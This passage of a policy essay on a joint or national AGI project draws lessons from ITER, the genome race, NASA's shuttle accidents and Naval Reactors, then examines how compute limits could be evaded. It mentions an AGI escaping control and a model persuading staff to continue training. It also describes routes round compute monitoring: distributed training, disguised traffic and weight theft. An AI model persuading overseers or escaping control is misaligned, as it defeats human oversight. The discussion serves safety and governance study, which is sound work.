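This arrangement makes costs hard to control. *Final Accounts 2025* (2026), from Fusion for Energy, the agency that supplies Europe's share, explains that a member earns a fixed credit for each component it delivers, whatever the work cost. The central organisation can change the design of a component that a member has to build, and Fusion for Energy says such changes were a major problem in past years. The members set up a central reserve fund in 2015 to pay for them.

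| | Earlier plan | Current plan |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2016, later 2025 | 2034 |
| First experiments with full fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |
| Europe's estimated bill | €21.2 billion (end of 2023) | €27.6 billion (end of 2025) |

The bill includes running costs and some related fusion research, and each figure is in the prices of its own year. ITER's construction accounts for €23.3 billion of the latest figure. If the other members' spending matched their formal shares, construction would cost about €51 billion in total. This estimate is rough because each member pays its own factories at its own prices, which is why ITER's director-general declined to give a total in 2024.

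Sharing out the work probably explains only part of the delay. ITER is the first machine of its kind, and the pandemic disrupted its suppliers. Engineers found cracks in cooling pipes, and the French nuclear regulator briefly halted assembly in 2022. But in 2014 an independent review had already found the project in "a malaise" and called for a management overhaul.

Progress on ITER has since improved. By July 2026 workers had installed the sixth of the reactor's nine main sections, almost six months ahead of the 2024 schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). That schedule had added nine years to the project. The European Court of Auditors found that the members were using it as a working plan without having formally approved it. Barabaschi (2025), the director-general, wrote that the members had since backed the timetable overall and, subject to their governments'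 agreement, the costs up to the end of 2028.

ITER has no exclusive rights, and its members run other fusion programmes alongside it. In November 2026 the French research minister announced a new ten-year national fusion strategy while visiting ITER's building site (World Nuclear News, *France launches roadmap for fusion energy development*, 2026). Britain chose its own fusion strategy in 2023 instead of rejoining the European programme. ITER also passes on what it learns to private fusion companies. The Court of Auditors warned that competing projects elsewhere could make ITER less relevant before it achieves its main goals.

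An AGI project that ran this late would lose its lead without becoming any safer. In the invented example, nine months of disputes over components would use up the project's whole lead over its foreign rival before the safety programme began. This is a reason to prefer Intelsat's method to designs that give every member a piece of the work. At Intelsat, one manager hired whichever contractor offered the best equipment at the best price, and considered nationality only when bids were comparable.

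ITER has survived political conflict. Russia was still a member in September 2026 despite European sanctions, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026). It is less clear whether rivals would stay together in a project with more immediate military value.

### The Human Genome Project

The Human Genome Project comes closest to an experiment on racing, because it had almost no competition for eight years before a serious rival appeared. It began in 1990 as a consortium of publicly funded laboratories. The American government paid for much of it, and the Wellcome Trust, a charity, funded a large share of the British work. The laboratories pooled their results without a treaty or formal votes. Under a 1996 agreement, they released new data publicly within 24 hours (miniPCR's *The Human Genome Project* gives a short account).

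In May 1998 the geneticist Craig Venter announced that a new company, Celera Genomics, would sequence the human genome by itself. According to Macmillan's *Why is knowing the sequence of the human genome important?*, the work would take three years and cost $300 million, about a tenth of what the public project expected to spend.

The public laboratories cut the DNA into large pieces, worked out where each piece belonged, and then sequenced the pieces one by one. Celera instead cut up the whole genome at once, sequenced millions of small fragments, and used computers to put them in order. This was faster, but critics expected the result to be full of mistakes.

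Within months, the public project had moved its finishing date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft by 2001, as yourgenome's *Why was there a race to sequence the human genome?* and Time's *Racing to Map Our DNA* help show. Early in 1999 it moved the draft up again, to the spring of 2000. The project kept its map of the pieces, but its laboratories now produced a rough version of almost the whole genome first, rather than bringing each stretch up to the final standard before moving on.

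Celera probably wasn't the only reason the Human Genome Project moved up its deadlines. Progress Educational Trust's *Human Genome Project ahead of schedule* reported at the time that the project's leaders credited their efficient pilot phase, while some researchers pointed to the race. Sequencing machines were also improving, and the project had already revised its plan in 1993 because the work was going faster than expected. But setting two new deadlines within a year of Venter's announcement would be a large coincidence if Celera had played no part.

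Both sides announced drafts on June 26, 2000, and published them in February 2001. The public draft was still in about 400,000 fragments that computer scientists had to put in order. The laboratories then spent nearly three more years filling gaps and correcting errors. By April 2003, two years ahead of the original plan, they had covered about 99% of the part of the genome that contains most genes, with at most about one error per 10,000 letters. The race lowered the quality of the first version, but the final version still met a high standard.

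The genome precedent is encouraging about competition in general but less so about AGI. A mistake in a draft genome did little harm, and scientists could correct it later. People who worry about racing want AI developers to avoid releasing a rough version and fixing it afterwards. If an unsafe AGI escaped control, its developers might not have time to fix it.

The public project had no way to stop Celera, and publishing its data helped the company. Critics argued that Celera could not have finished in three years without that data. Publication also reduced what Celera stood to win, because the company couldn't own a sequence that anyone could download. Publishing an AI model's weights would similarly reduce the prize for winning, but it would also give the model to everyone who wanted to misuse it.

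### The four bodies compared

| | Intelsat | CERN | ITER | Human Genome Project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What members pooled | Satellites | Accelerators | One reactor | Sequencing and data |
| Who paid | Members, by expected use | Members, by national income | Europe almost half, six others equally | Governments and a charity |
| Votes | By share: US 61%, later at most 40% | One per country | Unanimous on main matters | No formal votes |
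| Time | 5 years to global coverage | 3 years to first accelerator | 28 years from treaty to planned start | 13 years |
| Exclusive rights | Partly, until 1973 | No | No | No |
| Outsiders | Small Soviet system, then many competitors | American laboratories, which later joined in | National and private programmes | Celera drew level in two years |

None of these bodies stopped a determined rival. Celera entered the genome race freely, Europe built its own rocket, and the Soviet Union never tried very hard to compete with Intelsat. The only capable competitor kept out was AT&T, which its own government excluded. This favours national projects in one respect, since a government can bind companies under its own laws far more easily than a group of governments can bind a foreign state.

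Intelsat had more of the features that an AGI project would need than the other three: shared ownership, commercial and strategic value, fast results and, for about a decade, a near-monopoly. But one country held most of the votes while the monopoly was at its strongest, and the monopoly depended on other countries' lack of rockets and expertise. CERN and ITER share control more evenly, and neither tries to exclude anyone. None of these cases combines evenly shared control with an enforced ban on outside development of a technology that the great powers badly wanted, which the Baruch Plan would have been the first to do.

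## How government programmes without rivals have handled safety

Even if a single project were far ahead of its rivals, its leaders would still have to choose to use the lead to work on safety. The Manhattan Project's leaders kept hurrying after they learned that Germany had no bomb, but they were working in wartime. Three other American programmes have longer records: the Space Shuttle, which lost two crews; the plants that made nuclear weapons, which contaminated the land around them; and the Navy's reactor programme, which has an excellent safety record.

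These cases show how a government monopoly can go wrong or right, but not how often, because they are not a random sample. The shuttle is well documented because two accidents led to official inquiries, and one of those inquiries picked out the Navy programme because of its record. Each programme also faced competition at times. The Soviet Union was building warheads and submarines too, and in the 1980s the shuttle competed with Europe's Ariane rocket to launch satellites.

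### Challenger

On January 28, 1986, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had leaked past a rubber O-ring seal in one of the booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching with the seals colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

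According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, managers at NASA's Marshall centre, which was responsible for the boosters, challenged the advice. Thiokol asked for a break, during which an executive told the head of engineering to put on his management hat. Four managers then made the final decision, without the other engineers, to recommend launching. The commission concluded that Thiokol had changed its position to accommodate a major customer. Four senior NASA officials, including the launch director, testified that they had never heard about the objection.

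Rockwell, which built the shuttle Challenger, warned NASA on the morning of the launch that it couldn't guarantee the ice on the launch pad was safe. The commission thought NASA seemed to want proof that launching was unsafe, when it should have wanted proof that it was safe.

NASA had a safety organisation, but nobody invited its staff to the discussion with Thiokol. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that one of them spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. In 1983 NASA stopped requiring project managers to report most safety problems to the shuttle programme's managers. The seals in the joint that failed had given trouble on one of the first nine flights and on more than half of the next 16, but nobody analysed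 the trend.

Much of the hurry came from NASA's own promises. It had advertised the shuttle as routine and economical, and planned 24 flights a year by 1990. Nine flights in 1985 had already strained its staff and spare parts. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch. Competition may still have contributed, since the flight rate was supposed to keep prices low for customers who could use Ariane instead.

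### Columbia

The Columbia accident is a better test than Challenger of what happens without a rival. After Challenger, President Reagan stopped NASA from launching private satellites, and a few years later the Cold War ended. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), NASA couldn't get larger budgets without Soviet competition to justify its projects, but it kept its ambitions and looked for savings. Over a decade, the shuttle budget lost about 40% of its purchasing power. The workforce fell from about 30,000 in 1993 to 17,500 in 2002, and NASA put off safety upgrades.

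Armstrong and colleagues predict that a lone team will be careful, but they don't consider the team's funders. When NASA's rival disappeared, its funders had less reason to pay for the programme, including its safety work.

Schedule pressure also returned. NASA needed the shuttle to build the International Space Station, and managers wanted to finish a section called Node 2 on time. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, that goal encouraged them to keep flying after a large piece of insulating foam hit a shuttle in late 2002. In January 2003, foam struck Columbia's wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers believed foam couldn't hurt the shuttle and decided the pictures weren't needed. Columbia broke up on its way home on February 1, killing all seven people aboard.

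The shuttle managers' confidence rested partly on 87 successful flights since Challenger. That record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because even if every flight had a 2% chance of disaster, there would be a 17% chance of 87 successes in a row (0.98⁸⁷). An AGI project that had trained many models without an accident could become overconfident for the same reason.

NASA told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this wasn't true in practice. The programmes still funded the safety offices that checked them, although the Challenger commission had called for an independent safety office in 1986 and government auditors had criticised the funding arrangement in 1990. One official held four safety roles at once and had to give an independent assessment of his own work.

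### The nuclear weapons plants

For decades, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successor, the Department of Energy, owned the plants that made American nuclear weapons, set most of their safety rules and checked their own compliance, largely in secret. The Hanford plant in Washington State began releasing radioactive iodine into the air in the 1940s. Most people who lived downwind learned about it only in 1986, when the department published thousands of pages of old records. Environmental crimes at the Rocky Flats plant, near Denver, came to light only after the FBI raided it in 1989. The company running the plant later pleaded guilty to them.

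These plants were part of an arms race, so they can't show how a project behaves without rivals. They are better evidence of how secrecy affects safety. The people exposed to the danger didn't know enough to object, and outside scientists couldn't check the plants' claims. A single AGI project would probably be just as secretive, to protect its model weights.

In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a panel of up to five experts, to oversee the weapons plants. The Department of Energy has to let the panel in and respond to its recommendations, but, as Hastings-Woodhouse points out, doesn't have to accept them.

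### The Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors, a joint organisation of the Navy and the Department of Energy, handles every stage of naval nuclear propulsion, from research to waste disposal. By 2003 its reactors had run for a combined 5,500 years and more without a reactor accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board cited it as an example for NASA.

The investigators gave most weight to the way Naval Reactors divides authority. The engineers who set technical requirements don't manage the budget or schedule, and the managers who run the budget and schedule can't waive those requirements. At NASA, shuttle managers controlled the requirements as well as the budget and schedule. Naval Reactors also treats safety as part of the engineers' own job, so safety doesn't depend on a separate office that managers can ignore.

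Other practices at Naval Reactors make it harder to miss bad news. Leaders ask for minority opinions, and if nobody offers one, management has to do the critical examination itself. Contractors submit formal, peer-reviewed written recommendations, whereas NASA often relied on slides. The director serves for at least eight years, and the programme records the reason for every technical requirement, so that later managers don't drop one without knowing its purpose. Between 1996 and 2003, Naval Reactors taught more than 5,000 of its people about the Challenger accident, while NASA itself had no comparable training.

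The Navy's nuclear safety record has limits. The Navy lost two nuclear submarines in the 1960s, the Thresher and the Scorpion. The loss of the Thresher killed 129 people, probably in part because its reactor shut down after a leak and left the crew without the power to surface. Such a shutdown doesn't count as a reactor accident. Naval engineers also work with physics they understand well and can keep a design for decades, whereas AI developers can't yet predict what their next model will be able to do.

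The Navy built most of this record while competing with the Soviet submarine fleet, whereas NASA lost Columbia after its main rival had gone. Two cases can't settle the matter, but they suggest that the absence of rivals is neither necessary nor sufficient for caution. How authority was divided inside the programme seems to have mattered more.

The investigators' third example also involves independent checking. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit, must verify that a rocket is ready before the US Air Force launches it. The corporation has no launch budget or schedule of its own to protect. Air Force launches failed 2.9% of the time, compared with 14.6% for commercial ones. The checks probably don't explain the whole difference, because the two groups may have used different rockets and had different budgets.

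### Seven safety features for an AGI project

Hastings-Woodhouse tried to design similar safeguards for an AGI project run by the US government, drawing on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. The paper takes no position on whether the government should create such a project. It would have the project's leaders keep assessing how hard alignment is, stay ready to abandon a fast route to AGI, and plan from the start for what happens afterwards. Its seven features are:

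1. **Information escalation:** rules and channels that bring dangers to the leaders' attention quickly, with protection for whistleblowers.
2. **Pause protocols:** agreed danger thresholds, and ways for both junior staff and leaders to stop training.
3. **Board oversight:** a civilian-led board of technical experts with legal power over training and internal use.
4. **Audit and risk monitoring:** internal auditors to check whether the safeguards work, alongside the risk monitoring team.
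5. **A geopolitics division:** analysts of foreign projects, kept apart from the developers, who might exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster.
6. **A verification project:** research on how to check compliance with an international agreement.
7. **An automated research plan:** limits on how far AI systems may speed up the project's own research.

If a team testing a half-trained model finds that it could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, the team must report this at once, because the capability is on a list drawn up in advance. The team must also report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) has grown by a set factor. The threshold for reporting is lower than the one for stopping, so that leaders hear about most dangers early.

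The warning goes to the board, senior officials, the auditors and the risk monitors at the same time. Hastings-Woodhouse models this on CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for reports to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Before the Challenger launch, by contrast, a single manager decided not to pass on the engineers' objection to his superiors.

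Any member of the technical staff can have the training run stopped by telling one designated colleague. That colleague doesn't interact with the model, because it might persuade them to let the run continue. Within about an hour, the person who asked for the pause must justify it to the auditors and risk monitors. If they find the threat credible, the case reaches the board and a senior official within several more hours. A saboteur could abuse this power, so Hastings-Woodhouse also considers a slower option in which staff could only request a pause.

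To restart training, the team would have to give the board a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the risk is acceptably low, and a supermajority of the board would have to approve the restart. On a five-member board with a two-thirds rule, two members could keep the run stopped. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding, unlike those of the weapons plants' safety board. If the danger looked likely to last, the geopolitics division would tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence, and seek a treaty.

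| Earlier failure | Feature meant to prevent it | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Thiokol's objection never reached senior officials | Urgent reports to several bodies at once | Staff must recognise the danger |
| NASA employees could stop work only on paper | A named colleague who carries out every pause | Staff may fear for their careers |
| NASA wanted proof that launching was unsafe | A safety case before restarting | Nobody can yet write one for much stronger models |
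| Shuttle managers paid for their own safety checks | A board and auditors outside the development teams | They need budgets the project can't cut |
| The weapons plants' owner policed itself in secret | A board with legal power, and whistleblower protection | The public still can't see classified evidence |

The third weakness matters most for racing. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that a project following these rules would have to pause, perhaps for a long time, until researchers made scientific breakthroughs, and accepts that delay. A board that feared a foreign rival might accept a weaker safety case instead of pausing, so the features work best for a project that already has a long lead.

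### Would bureaucracy help?

A large government project might be slow even without safety rules. Progress in AI depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire, which experiments to run and how to fix failed training runs. When several companies compete, the best-run one determines how fast the field's leading edge advances, but a single project might not be run as well. Suppose five companies have the same computing power, and each works at a random speed, with all speeds between 50% and 150% of the average equally likely. The fastest would typically work at about 133%, so a merged project working at the average speed would be a quarter slower. Pooled computing power could make up some or all of the difference.

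People who think AI is advancing too fast may welcome slower progress. If every frontier developer is inside the project, safety researchers get more time with each model, but medical advances and other benefits come later.

The same slowness could be dangerous for a national project. In the invented example, losing six months to bureaucracy would leave the merged project with too short a lead for its safety programme.

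Bureaucracy can also make a project less careful. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, managers during Columbia's last flight spent at least as much time checking that people followed procedure as finding out why anyone wanted pictures of the wing. Naval Reactors also has plenty of paperwork, but people there must use it to explain technical decisions and record disagreement. In an AGI project, slow approval of a new computer would delay safety researchers as much as anyone else, without helping them understand the model.

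### Racing between teams

Even after companies merge into a single project, their teams could still race for computing power, promotion or the chance to train the next big model. A team that reported a danger and paused might lose its computers to one that hadn't looked as hard for problems.

NASA had a milder version of this problem. In 1994 the White House budget office ruled that any cost overruns on the space station had to come out of the human spaceflight budget, where the shuttle was the only other large programme. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reports that NASA moved $190 million from the shuttle to the station in 1997 alone. Its centres were also territorial. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident was troubled by the Marshall Space Flight Center's tendency to keep serious problems to itself and try to solve them internally.

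Contractors could have similar incentives. MacAskill's coalition project might hire more than one AI company, and each would want the next contract. If the project were the only lawful buyer of frontier training, a company that annoyed it would have nowhere else to sell that work. Thiokol's reversal suggests that a contractor may set aside safety concerns to please an important customer.

One advantage of a single project over separate companies is that its leaders can change the rules for everyone at once. They could guarantee a team its computing power during a pause, make all the teams stop at the same checkpoint, or limit how much any team speeds up its research with AI. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a hard limit on this speedup for the whole project, because work that went 30 times faster might need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. Competing companies would need an enforceable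 agreement to do the same, but a project's leaders could order it, provided they weren't in a hurry themselves.

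## Could outsiders be kept from racing?

A single project can spend a long time on safety work only while no outsider is close to catching up. The outsider might be a rival great power, a company in a member country that trains models in secret, or anyone who obtains a model that somebody else published or failed to secure. Governments have different tools against each, and some of those tools will stop working sooner than others.

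*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) covers the ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett works at MIRI and starts from the treaty Scher and colleagues proposed there, so the aim is a halt rather than a joint project. But a project with exclusive rights would need much the same limits, monitoring and research restrictions.

### A rival great power

Controlling the supply of chips is the best way to keep a rival state from racing. A few factories make nearly all high-end AI chips, and a handful of companies supply the memory and lithography machines those factories need. Barnett expects that governments could track new chips fairly easily while production is this concentrated. That could change if more countries learned to make the chips, but new manufacturing processes have usually taken decades to mature.

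Chips that companies have already sold are harder to find. Smugglers leave no formal records, a government that expects a ban may stockpile, and armed forces may refuse to declare the chips in their own data centres. Most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres, which helps inspectors, but a secret programme needs only a certain number of chips, which could be a small share of the world's total. If the world had ten million advanced chips and inspectors accounted for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough to train a frontier model, which takes 10,000 to 100,000 by Barnett's figures.

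Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to check what the chips are doing. Ideally, monitoring equipment would distinguish training from inference (running a finished model) and reveal nothing else. So far only prototypes exist, and engineers would have to harden them against attacks by a state. If rivals didn't trust the equipment, they could demand to see everything that ran on each other's chips, or switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they were off. Switching them off would be convincing, but everyone would lose the economic benefits of the AI they already had.

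A state can also refuse inspectors altogether. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, but Barnett thinks leaders are unlikely to accept anything similar for AI today. Satellite images, electricity use and purchase records could partly replace inspections where inspectors can't enter.

The remaining options are rewards and threats. MacAskill's plan would reward countries that stop frontier training with trade and cheap access to AI, which should appeal most to those with little chance of winning the race. Threats are a problem when the holdout has nuclear weapons. Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to impose the same restraint on others, by force if necessary. This is more plausible for a general halt than for a single project. A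 government in the project hasn't given up frontier AI, so a threat to bomb a rival's data centre would look like an attempt to protect a monopoly, and allies might not support it.

### Companies inside member countries

Within their own territory, governments can license large training runs, inspect data centres and prosecute people who break the rules. Barnett suggests that they also require new AI chips to report their location in order to work, and limit small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips. Those buyers could instead rent computing power in large, easily tracked data centres.

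A company trying to evade the rules would need skilled people as well as chips. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so colleagues might notice if a group of them disappeared into a secret programme, and any of them could report it. The company would also struggle to make money from an illegal model, since customers would ask where it came from. It could still use the model internally, for example to speed up its own research.

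The main technical way around the rules is distributed training, in which a developer splits one large run among many clusters that are each small enough to be legal. Frontier companies and smaller groups publish research on how to do this efficiently. Governments could respond by lowering the permitted cluster size, limiting a cluster's memory, or asking internet providers to look for the traffic these runs produce. But a lower size limit would mean inspecting many more ordinary users, and a competent company might disguise its traffic.

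Barnett expects AI companies to lobby against restraint, because the people who run them tend to believe in the technology and stand to gain enormously from it. A single project might face less lobbying if it bought out the leading companies or hired them as contractors. Their owners would then profit from the monopoly, so they would want the ban enforced on everyone else but be less willing to see the project pause.

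### How long a limit on training compute would last

A limit on training compute works only until better algorithms let developers reach the same capabilities with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast algorithms are improving. They used scores on 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on one scale of capability. To see how much capability extra compute provides by itself, they compared models within three of Meta's Llama families, where the models share a training recipe but differ in size. They attributed the rest of the improvement at the frontier to better algorithms.

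They expressed an AI model's capability as *k* log *F* + *b*, where *F* is its training compute, *k* is the return on compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. They estimated *k* at 0.168 and found that *b* rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. After *t* years it will take 10²⁶/6ᵗ. The last column of the table shows how long the training run would take on 16 H100 chips if each chip performed about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its peak. Sixteen H100s is the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored.

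| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 500 years |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 83 years |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 14 years |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 2.3 years |
| 4 | 7.7 × 10²² | 5 months |

After three years, the run takes about 5 × 10²³ operations, half of Scher and colleagues' proposed cap of 10²⁴. After four years, someone could finish it in five months on a cluster that no inspector would visit.

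This calculation assumes that efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, that outsiders learn about the improvements, and that the rate is the same for large and small training runs. Ho and colleagues make the last assumption because they lack the data to test it. The calculation also ignores memory limits. Training takes several times as much memory as storing the finished model, so 16 chips might be too few for a very large model, however long they ran.

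The rate of improvement is very uncertain. The three Llama families imply four-fold, five-fold and 20-fold improvements a year, and the full range runs from no improvement to 50-fold. An older paper, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020), found a 44-fold improvement in image recognition between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations would stay above the 10²⁴ cap for eight and a half years. This would fall to about four years at three-fold a year, two and a half at six-fold, and little more than one at 60-fold, the highest estimate Barnett cites.

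A treaty could slow the trend by restricting research, but Barnett considers progress in algorithms almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can make researchers forget a method. Restrictions on human researchers would also achieve much less once AI systems could do the research themselves.

The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate of how long a project could pause. If an outsider can use only a tenth as much computing power for a training run, and efficiency improves sixfold a year, it will match the paused project in about 15 months. With a hundredth as much, it will take about 31 months. The project in the invented example could finish its four-month safety programme in either case, but a three-year programme would be too long. These estimates apply only if the outsider starts with the same algorithms. An outsider with worse algorithms would need longer, and one that copied the project's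 models could catch up sooner.

### Anthropic's figures for its own models

In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stated in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that outside estimates had typically been too high. MacAskill's coalition would require its members to get approval only above 10²⁷ operations, so a company could have trained most of that year's Claude models without approval.

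The table above also looks optimistic given these figures. If a capability takes 3 × 10²⁵ operations today instead of 10²⁶, everything in the table happens about eight months earlier.

Anthropic's policy proposals have also moved toward a lower compute threshold. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would miss some capable models. Anthropic called that figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵.

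At a sixfold annual rate of improvement, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have to be cut further, to below 5 × 10²² within three years, to keep covering the same capabilities. That is less than a sixth of the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020, so the rule would cover many developers who were far from the frontier.

In the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the first commenter called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on verifying computing power. Another thought it made secret projects easier, so a pause couldn't last as long. A third, Vladimir Nesov, pointed out that the claim covered only "most" Claude models, so the strongest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, may have used more computing power. If the most dangerous capabilities appear only in those models, a threshold of 10²⁶ might still catch them for a while.

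Limits on total computing power may last longer than limits on single training runs. Developers use computing power for experiments as well as for the final run, and Kaplan still calls it "perhaps the most important resource" in AI research. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by Epoch AI, puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. An outsider without a similar budget could repeat a known method but would struggle to discover the next one.

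Governments could also limit capability directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each company set limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A company would cross each limit only after reaching a milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. Kaplan welcomed the idea but sees drawbacks in basing limits on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, so a company could stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Rivals would also have to trust each other's measurements or let inspectors test their unreleased models.

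### Learning from a rival's answers

A developer can save much of the work by training a new model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) supports the general claim. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

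Those documents show that distillation is common, but not how much it has helped. One American official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government has an interest in blaming copying, and the developers in playing it down. Distillation could weaken American chip controls because it gives Chinese companies another way to gain capability. The sixfold estimate doesn't account for it, since Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their data.

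Distillation helps followers catch up with an existing model more than it helps anyone take the lead. That is still a problem for a paused project, because others can catch up while it waits. The project could keep its best model to itself, since outsiders need to see a model's answers to distil it, but then it would have less to offer the outsiders whose cooperation it wanted. MacAskill's plan is especially vulnerable to this problem because it relies on cheap access as a reward.

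### Published and stolen models

Companies publish the weights of some models. Epoch AI puts the gap between the best open and closed models at four months, so outsiders soon get models close to the frontier for free. A national project could stop its own country's companies from publishing weights, but many of the strongest open models come from China.

Stealing weights is easier than most industrial espionage because the files are so small. By Barnett's figures, the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training a frontier model also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, along with saved intermediate versions. A spy might recover weights from a chip through a side-channel attack, which infers secrets from physical traces such as power use. The developer's own staff would find any kind of theft much easier.

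The danger from stolen weights depends on how many chips the thief has. A small group could run the model and perhaps misuse it, but would have too few chips to train its successor. A great power could run many copies, continue the training and catch up with the project on the day of the theft. Theft by a great power is therefore the bigger worry for racing. The distinction would matter less if the model could do AI research, since even a small group might then use it to find better algorithms.

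Governments can do little to stop people from using a model once its weights are out. A model that took tens of thousands of chips to train may run on a few, so enforcement would mean monitoring very small clusters. Barnett rates both developing and publishing a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Even the project couldn't credibly promise to delete such a model, because nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. If a global project broke up, each former member could suspect the others of keeping a copy.

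Prevention has drawbacks too. Katzke and Futerman (2025) warn in *The Manhattan Trap* that isolating the computers and monitoring the staff, as MAGIC would, could deter talented researchers. They also warn that concentrating the project in a few secure places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman's main argument is that a national race to superintelligence is self-defeating. They write that the case for racing rests on two assumptions. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, enough to overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. The other is that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They accept both assumptions without arguing for them and ask what would follow.

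If China makes the same assumptions, it must regard an American superintelligence project as a threat to its existence. It could try to steal the project's work and keep pace. If security prevented this, China's remaining option would be to stop the project before it finished, with cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a limited nuclear strike. Good security would therefore protect the American lead but also make an attack more likely.

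Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid a Chinese response. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might hide its progress, but its buildings, energy use and purchases would reveal a project of that size. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States had no time to spare for safety.

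The same assumptions make the project more dangerous even if nobody attacks it. A system could overpower every army and rival AI only if its abilities grew very quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. Even if the alignment work succeeded, whoever controlled the system could use it to end democracy at home.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that thinks the other will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above about 11%, so even quite unreliable inspections could give a state enough confidence to hold back.

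But that figure depends on the payoffs, which Katzke and Futerman invented to explain the idea. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above 50%. If it were worth more than 10, each state would race even if it were certain that the other wouldn't. The main disagreement is about how good a lone victory would be, and a government that is confident about alignment will value it much more than one that isn't.

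Katzke and Futerman also show how a state could race even if it believes that racing might destroy it. Suppose American leaders think their own project has a 10% chance of escaping control. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which they consider just as bad, so they will go ahead. Inspections that cut the risk from China to below 10% would reverse the decision.

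The argument is weakest on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect cheating to be easy to spot because superintelligence would need the very largest data centres, though they acknowledge that better algorithms or distributed training could change this. Anthropic's figures suggest that this change may already be happening. Katzke and Futerman also think that fear of war might be enough to deter cheating, but it can only deter cheating that somebody can detect.

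### Would a rival sabotage the project?

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the related prediction that rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. They call the resulting stand-off Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence, and think it could discourage such bids.

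Rendall and colleagues see reasons to doubt that a rival would go so far as to attack. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, so political leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine a state attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. They think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI systems were visibly and quickly improving themselves. Katzke and Futerman cite some evidence from a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict, though the players weren't risking their own cities.

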